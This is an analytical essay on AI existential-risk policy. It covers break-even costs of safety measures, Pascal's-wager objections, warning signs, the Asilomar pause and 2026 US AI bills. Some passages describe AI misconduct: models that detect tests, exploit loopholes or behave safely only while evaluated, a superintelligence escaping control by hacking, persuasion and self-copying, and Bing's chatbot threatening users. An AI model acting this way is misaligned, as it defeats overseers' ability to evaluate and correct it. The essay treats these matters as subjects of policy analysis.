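Nielsen expects people to discover such recipes eventually under present institutions, and thinks superintelligence would probably speed this up. An AI that obeyed its users perfectly wouldn't prevent this, since a user might ask it for the recipe. He admits that this is hard to argue for, because if he could describe a recipe in detail, it wouldn't take a superintelligence to find it, and publishing it would be a bad idea.

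Deutsch thinks the urn is misleading because, as he told Walker, each white ball people draw leaves fewer black ones. Fundamental knowledge in particular can protect people from dangers they don't yet know about. For example, someone who understands how viruses work is better prepared for one that hasn't appeared yet. Deutsch also points out that many more people could work on countermeasures than might try to destroy civilisation, though he thinks too few work on them. He argues that Bostrom's remedy would slow the growth of the knowledge people need to survive, and he calls it a recipe for totalitarianism.

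Deutsch supports this with history. At least half a dozen human species could create explanatory knowledge, as their campfires show, and all but one are extinct. Every civilisation before the present one also ended. Deutsch thinks that none of them was destroyed by too much science, and that a little more knowledge about hygiene, farming or irrigation would have saved them all.

Taleb's arithmetic partly supports Deutsch. A society that stops learning faces about the same risk from plagues and asteroids every century, and one of them will probably destroy it eventually. So stopping all draws from the urn is not safe either.

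But the history is weaker evidence about black balls than it seems. The Romans and other ancient civilisations didn't have enough science to destroy themselves with it, so the fact that none did is little reassurance about advanced technology. Deutsch's confidence that the next discoveries will protect people is also a forecast of future knowledge.

The large number of defenders may not help if attack is much easier than defence. Nielsen considers what he calls dominant recipes for ruin, which people could hardly defend against, no matter what else they knew. If there were an easy way to make a large black hole on Earth, the only protection would probably be to suppress the research that led to it. He finds that example implausible but takes more seriously the possibility of a self-replicating machine that is easy to make and hard to stop.

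For other dangers, much depends on the order of discoveries. Nielsen's example is missile defence, which would have had a very different effect if it had come before intercontinental missiles. Deutsch is right that a discovery can remove a black ball from the urn, but only if it comes before somebody draws the ball.

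## Investigating, preparing and restricting under unknown odds

A government that wants a defence against dangerous AI ready before it is needed has to start funding it while the odds of a catastrophe are still unknown. It only has to judge whether the odds are high enough to justify a particular measure, and some measures require far higher odds than others.

### How likely is likely enough?

Suppose a measure costs *C* and removes a share *r* of the risk of a catastrophe, which would cause a loss of *L*. If the probability of the catastrophe is *p*, the measure prevents an expected loss of *p* × *r* × *L*. It is worth having if this is more than *C*, so it breaks even when

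*p* = *C* / (*r* × *L*).

The formula requires a dollar value for the loss. If each of the eight billion people alive counts for $1 million, the loss from extinction is $8,000 trillion. The $1 million figure and every cost and share in this table are invented for illustration.

| Measure | Cost | Share of the risk it removes | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful research | $1 billion | 1% | 1 in 80,000 |
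| Nearly useless research | $1 billion | 0.001% | 1.25% |
| Effective restriction | $10 trillion | 50% | 0.25% |
| Leaky restriction | $10 trillion | 5% | 2.5% |

Justifying the effective restriction takes a probability of danger 200 times higher than justifying the useful research. Someone who puts the danger at one in 10,000 should therefore pay for the research and oppose the restriction, and these positions are consistent. At these prices, the median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament (0.38%) would accept the effective restriction and reject the leaky one, while the median AI expert (3%) would accept both.

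Even inexpensive research, if it removes almost none of the risk, needs a higher probability of catastrophe to justify it than a restriction that works, and nobody knows beforehand what share of the risk a research programme will remove. The thresholds in the table also depend on the value placed on a life and the number of deaths. Valuing each life at $10 million makes every threshold ten times lower, and assuming a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity makes every threshold ten times higher.

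A measure that raises the risk of catastrophe is never worth taking, even if it is free and the catastrophe is very likely. Narayanan and Kapoor think restrictions on AI would probably raise the risk. Suppose a government isn't sure, and gives the $10 trillion restriction a 60% chance of halving the risk and a 40% chance of increasing it by half. On average the restriction removes 10% of the risk (0.6 × 50% − 0.4 × 50%), so it breaks even if the probability of catastrophe is 1.25%. That is five times the break-even probability for a restriction certain to halve the risk, but the restriction could still be justified.

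### Pascal's wager

Anyone can make a measure look worthwhile in this formula by assuming a large enough loss. In the seventeenth century, Blaise Pascal argued that people should act as if God exists, because even a small chance of eternal damnation outweighs anything they might give up on Earth. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor find the same reasoning in the AI safety community. By this reasoning, if extinction also counts as the loss of everyone who might ever have lived, the loss is practically unlimited, and preventing extinction should be everyone's top priority all the time.

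Deutsch made the complaint more vividly in the dialogue with Pinker that Walker recorded. In his view, anyone who answers "one in a million" when asked the probability of AI doom has lost the argument, because the other person will reply that one in a million is much too high for the end of civilisation, so everyone must do what the worriers want, whatever the sacrifice.

That reply works only if the loss is infinite. If the loss is $8,000 trillion, someone who puts the odds at one in a million concedes that it is worth paying up to $8 billion to remove the danger completely, or $80 million for a measure that removes a hundredth of it. Even $8 billion is less than a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together now earn in a year, and it would not come close to justifying a halt to AI development.

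Deutsch's worry applies again if future people count as well. If there might be a million of them for every person alive today, the same answer would allow spending $8,000 trillion, roughly seventy years of the world's output. It seems wrong to give future people no weight. But a government can justify cheap measures without counting them, and it should be suspicious of any expensive measure that is worth the money only if they are counted.

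The other reply is that the probabilities in this dispute are not tiny. *Response to Oren Etzioni's "How to know if artificial intelligence is about …"*, a LessWrong post, puts the chance that human-level AI will arrive soon much higher than the chance of having a car accident today or of a house burning down. On that view, anyone who calls preparing for AI a Pascal's wager should say the same of seat belts and home insurance.

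Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a 1% risk, which they say would justify spending vastly more on safety and considering a halt to AI development if billions of lives are at stake. That is true, but acting on a 1% risk isn't Pascal's wager, since nobody would call it a wager to ground an airliner with a 1% chance of crashing. Their main objection is that nobody can justify the 1% estimate, which would be a fair objection even if the stakes were small.

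In a 2023 article for the magazine Noema, four AI researchers, including Richards and Agüera y Arcas, ask why people who accept the wager don't want to outlaw advanced chips and bomb data centres. They infer that most AI researchers privately regard extinction as a distant prospect. But a person can take the danger seriously and still oppose bombing data centres because they think it would start a war.

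Their better point is that money and attention are limited. The formula compares a measure only with doing nothing, but the money could be spent on something else. If a health charity can save a life for $5,000, a billion dollars would save 200,000 people. Spending the billion on research that removes 1% of the risk of extinction would match that only if the probability of extinction were at least 0.25%, not 1 in 80,000. Richards and colleagues accept that some research on extinction is worthwhile, and deny only that it should be a global priority like pandemics or nuclear war. They also fear that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms such as mass surveillance. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, looked for evidence of such a distraction and didn't find it.

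### When to start

Research that is worth doing may still be worth postponing if it would achieve more later. Russell argued against waiting by comparing advanced AI to an asteroid due to hit Earth in 2069, since nobody can tell beforehand how long a solution will take.

The economist Robin Hanson disputed this in *Russell's Human Compatible*, his review of the book that made the comparison. Hanson noticed that Russell wants the whole field to change what it builds, though Russell sometimes sounds as if he is asking only for a few bright people to look into the problem. Russell wants researchers to stop building machines that pursue fixed objectives and instead build machines that work out what people want from what they do. He also thought superintelligence might be eighty years off, with several major breakthroughs still to come.

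Hanson doubts that anyone can usefully prepare for a system whose design is unknown. It might turn out to be a collection of narrow services, none able to do much harm. Engineers have almost always waited until they had a fairly concrete design before working out how to stop it failing. Hanson thinks the warning about superintelligence is more like a warning about nuclear weapons in the year 1500 than one about the asteroid. The best response in 1500 would have been to save general resources and wait to learn more.

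The history of AI safety partly supports Hanson, since safety methods designed for the hand-written AI that Yudkowsky expected in 2006 would be of little use on today's neural networks. But nobody in 1500 was trying to build a nuclear weapon, whereas some companies today hope to build superintelligence. Hanson's objection is also weaker now than when the review appeared in 2020, because these companies have published a great deal about how their present systems work, and researchers can experiment on those systems.

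The next design may still be different, and the formula can include that possibility. If there is a 90% chance that the $1 billion of useful research is about the wrong kind of machine, the research removes 0.1% of the risk on average instead of 1%, and breaks even at odds of 1 in 8,000 instead of 1 in 80,000. So even a large chance of wasted work is a weak objection to cheap research, though it is a much stronger objection to making an entire industry change its methods, as Russell proposed.

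### Waiting for signs

Hanson expects people to know a lot more a decade before the danger arrives. A decade would be enough time if preparing took eight years, but not if it took twenty.

Oren Etzioni was more specific. In a 2020 article in MIT Technology Review, he listed four "canaries", named after the birds that miners took underground because bad air killed them first. If one died, it would mean a breakthrough in AI was on the way. Here is what has happened to them.

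- *Choosing what to learn.* Etzioni wrote that a person learning to park sets a goal, collects examples and notices mistakes, and that machines could do none of this for themselves. AI agents now do some of it. One of the agents listed by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, is The AI Scientist-v2, which proposes machine-learning experiments, runs them and writes up the results.
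- *Driving as well as a person.* Waymo runs taxis without drivers in several American cities and reports far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers have. The taxis keep to areas that the company has mapped.
- *Working as a doctor.* In a study that Nature published in 2025, a Google system questioned actors playing patients, by text, and diagnosed them more accurately than family doctors did. It couldn't examine anyone, and a real doctor's job includes much more.
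- *Holding a real conversation.* Etzioni told Amazon's Alexa that a trophy wouldn't fit into a carry-on bag because "it" was too large, and Alexa had no idea what to suggest. Chatbots have handled such questions easily for years. Richards and colleagues wrote in 2023 that some systems could already pass for human over a phone call.

Etzioni agreed with Ng that worrying about the dangers of AI was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars, but only until the warning signs he called "canaries" began to appear. The sign for conversation has now appeared, and the other three have at least partly appeared.

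They may not have been very good canaries, because chatbots have been able to discuss almost anything since late 2022 and nobody has announced a superintelligence. Conversation may well have turned out to be easier than it looked, as a sceptic can say, but people can say that about any sign once it has appeared. A sign is useful only if people agree beforehand what they will do when they see it. Some companies have promised to take certain precautions if their models reach certain abilities. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated such safety plans in 2025, and nearly all of the plans are voluntary.

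Etzioni also expected "ample time" after the first sign to design off switches and decide what AI must never do. The LessWrong poster replies that the signs were supposed to mean human-level AI was close, so they can't also mean there is plenty of time. The poster adds that, by the same reasoning, a government would spend nothing on disease control until an outbreak had begun.

Richards and colleagues rely on "checkpoints", steps that people would have to take before an AI could wipe them out. People supply the electricity, chips and data centres that an AI needs. Richards and colleagues argue that until machines can run every mine, port and chip factory, a superintelligence would have as much reason to preserve humanity as people have to preserve the plants that make their oxygen. Automating the whole economy would take a long time, and people could stop at any stage. They could also refuse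 to give AI control of weapons.

Swoboda and colleagues doubt that the checkpoints would still work once a superintelligence existed, because it could earn money on financial markets, break into military networks, persuade people to help, and keep copies of itself in many places. They assume that a superintelligence would be good at nearly everything, which many critics dispute. A simpler weakness of the checkpoints is that an AI could kill humanity without an automated economy. It would need one to survive afterwards, but a badly designed system might not plan that far ahead.

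Swoboda and colleagues think the most promising checkpoint is the decision whether to build such a machine at all. People would have to recognise that the next system was dangerous, and then everyone able to build it would have to hold back. Neither is easy, because new abilities sometimes appear without warning and companies have a financial reason to play down a danger. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked AI companies to pause training their most powerful models for six months, and none of the leading companies did.

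Recognising the danger has since become harder. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and find loopholes in the tests. A model that behaves differently when it detects a test could have a dangerous ability that nobody discovers before its release.

### The pause that biologists agreed

Biologists had to make a similar decision in the 1970s, after they learned to splice DNA from one organism into another. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had planned to put genes from a virus that causes tumours in animals into bacteria that live in the human gut. Nobody knew whether such bacteria could escape and spread cancer, and biologists had no past cases from which to estimate the odds. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter that asked scientists everywhere to postpone the most worrying experiments.

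About 140 people, most of them scientists, met the following February at Asilomar, on the California coast. They replaced the pause with precautions that depended on how dangerous each kind of experiment seemed. The safest experiments needed little more than ordinary good practice. Riskier ones needed sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside them. The scientists agreed to hold off on a few experiments, such as those with genes from the most dangerous germs.

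In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned this scheme into rules for the research it funded. From the end of 1978 it relaxed the rules in stages, as experience and deliberate tests did not reveal the dangers people had feared. In 1982 American regulators approved human insulin made by modified bacteria.

The biologists therefore paused without knowing the odds of harm, and they still had no proof of safety when they resumed. James Watson, who had signed the letter, later decided that the worry had been unfounded. The danger does seem to have been small, but nobody knew that in 1974, and the pause delayed a young field by only about seven months.

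AI is a harder case. Most of the biologists depended on public grants, which an agency could withdraw from anyone who broke the rules. AI companies have private money and are racing one another. The biologists could also test the danger on a small scale. In one experiment, scientists put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria, exposed mice to them, and found the bacteria much less infectious than the virus. Researchers can run similar tests on current AI systems, but the results may not hold for a system smarter than the people testing it.

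Grading precautions by apparent danger is easier to copy than the pause. A government can leave alone a program that sorts photographs and inspect one that can plan cyberattacks, then loosen or tighten the rules as it learns more.

### Acting in order to find out

The biologists could revise their rules because evidence came in faster than the experiments became more dangerous. AI may become more dangerous faster than evidence comes in. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". Governments may lock in measures that don't work or do harm if they act early, but may leave people unprotected if they wait for conclusive evidence. The more than 100 experts who contributed to the assessment, some of whom disagree sharply about extinction, recommend no particular policy.

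The dilemma is less severe when the purpose of acting is to get evidence. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) distinguish rules about what developers may do from rules about how they do it. Similarly, a food regulator can ban an ingredient or require companies to list their ingredients on the packet. If the regulator doesn't know whether an ingredient is harmful, it has a reason to require the list sooner, even though it may also have a reason to delay the ban.

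They list 15 rules of the labelling kind for AI. Developers would have to register their most advanced models, let outsiders assess them, write down how to shut them off, and report serious incidents. Whistleblowers would have legal protection. By their count, the European Union had nine of the 15 fully in place by February 2025. The United States and Britain each had one, a government institute that studies AI.

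Casper and colleagues also accuse people who oppose regulation of asking for evidence as a way to delay it. They quote a cancer doctor who told the US Congress in 1965 to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence", alongside very similar remarks from politicians who opposed a Californian AI bill in 2024. The comparison is a bit unfair. By 1965 there was strong evidence that smoking caused cancer, while the case for an AI catastrophe is still mostly theoretical, so asking for more evidence about AI could be reasonable even if it was an excuse in the tobacco debate.

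But they have a good reply to anyone who sincerely wants more evidence: the companies hold much of it. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot began threatening users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Companies don't have to disclose such evidence, so governments that wait for it may wait a long time.

Casper and colleagues also criticized a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani and 16 others, which argued that governments should have strong evidence of a risk before adopting any policy that would be hard to reverse. They called its proposals unworkably vague and complained that five of the 17 had not disclosed their ties to industry. Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2025), including Narayanan, later argued in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, published in *Science*, that policy should produce evidence as well as be based on it, and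 that disagreement among experts is a reason to collect evidence faster. The two sides still differ about how much evidence a restriction needs, but they now want many of the same disclosure rules. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also supports many of these rules, and calls on governments to set up reporting by the leading developers.

A made-up example shows how valuable the evidence could be. Suppose a government thinks there is a 10% chance that advanced AI has a 2% risk of causing extinction, and a 90% chance that it has none. The average risk is 0.2%, so the effective restriction, which breaks even at 0.25%, isn't worth its $10 trillion cost. If the government could find out which is true, and the risk turned out to be 2%, the restriction would prevent an expected loss of $80 trillion, for a net gain of $70 trillion. There is a 10% chance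 of this, so finding out is worth up to $7 trillion. Even a research programme with a 1% chance of settling the question would be worth $70 billion, even if the research itself didn't make any AI system safer.

The answer has to arrive in time, though, and people have to believe it. Company reports may be perfunctory, and tests of present models may be a poor guide to later ones. Casper and colleagues also dismiss the burden on developers rather quickly. A small company will find 15 sets of paperwork harder to handle than a company with a large legal department will. Some people object that disclosure will lead to restrictions later. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the evidence persuaded lawmakers, and it is hard to see what would be wrong with that.

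### Resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that make sense across a wide range of risk estimates and would help even if the risk were negligible. A reader of their essay asked whether the policies shouldn't also help if the risk is high.

The 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, mainly proposes resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. It also makes reducing uncertainty a policy goal in its own right. A later essay for the institute by the same writers suggests paying experts to find flaws in the software of hospitals, schools and power grids, and screening orders for synthetic DNA more carefully. These measures would also help against ordinary criminals and diseases. In the break-even formula, such benefits are subtracted from the cost of a measure. If they exceed the cost, the measure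 is worth taking even when the probability of an AI catastrophe is zero.

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer this to keeping powerful AI out of most people's hands, which they call nonproliferation. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is very hard to get, but the main techniques for building AI are public, and models that anyone can download are only months behind the best. A government that relied on controlling access would need ever stricter controls, and a cheaper way to train models could suddenly make those controls ineffective. They still see some value in testing models before release, because it gives defenders time to prepare.

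They point to computer security as a precedent. Programs that find software flaws far faster than any person have been free to download for years. Both attackers and the people who maintained the software could use them, and security improved. The change was rough at first, when teenagers could bring down large shopping sites.

This is a strong case for resilience against attacks that people can recover from. Nobody can recover from extinction, so resilience helps there only if it stops a disaster from growing that large. Some of the measures in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay also assume that AI will remain under human control, which people who warn of disaster question. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes another of the essay's assumptions. Narayanan and Kapoor expect advanced AI to spread slowly through the economy, which would leave time to adapt. The AI Futures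 Project, which also produced *AI 2027*, expects neither the advances nor the spread to be slow. In that case, a hospital that needs five years to replace its computers might have only one.

Narayanan and Kapoor concede that American governments have been bad at this sort of work. It takes new laws, money and cooperation between many agencies, while a president can restrict a company with one order. They think such orders are appealing partly because they are easy, and they see bypassing the normal lawmaking process as a reason against a measure.

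### Proposals in Congress

Members of the US Congress have proposed both kinds of measure. In July 2026, a bipartisan group introduced the FRONTIER Act, which was mainly about investigation (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Under a single set of national rules, the largest developers would have to accept independent audits, report incidents and assess catastrophic risks.

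By September, some senators wanted to go much further. *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes Kennedy's plan and Bernie Sanders's proposal to ban superintelligence. Neither proposal had a date for a vote.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that were before Congress in early December, including a revised FRONTIER Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate advanced models and block dangerous ones, and none would override stricter state laws.

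| Proposal | Measures that investigate | Measures that restrict |
|---|---|---|
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Evaluations of advanced models | Power to block dangerous models |
| MONITOR Act | Evaluations of advanced models | The same power, and no release without approval |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Evaluations, with government evaluators inside companies | The same power, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

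A power to block models is easier to justify than Sanders's ban, because the government would use it only after an evaluation had found something wrong. By then harm would look more likely than it does today, and the restriction would affect one model instead of the whole field. The MONITOR Act's approval rule is somewhere in between, since harmless models would have to wait too. But this reasoning depends on evaluations that can detect the danger. If a dangerous model can detect that it is being tested, it may behave safely during the test and be approved.

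The White House has meanwhile told the leading developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, but most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not start until 18 months after it became law. If *AI 2027* is right that AI will be able to replace a company's best researchers in 2027, a law passed in January would begin to limit the growth of AI's abilities about a year too late.
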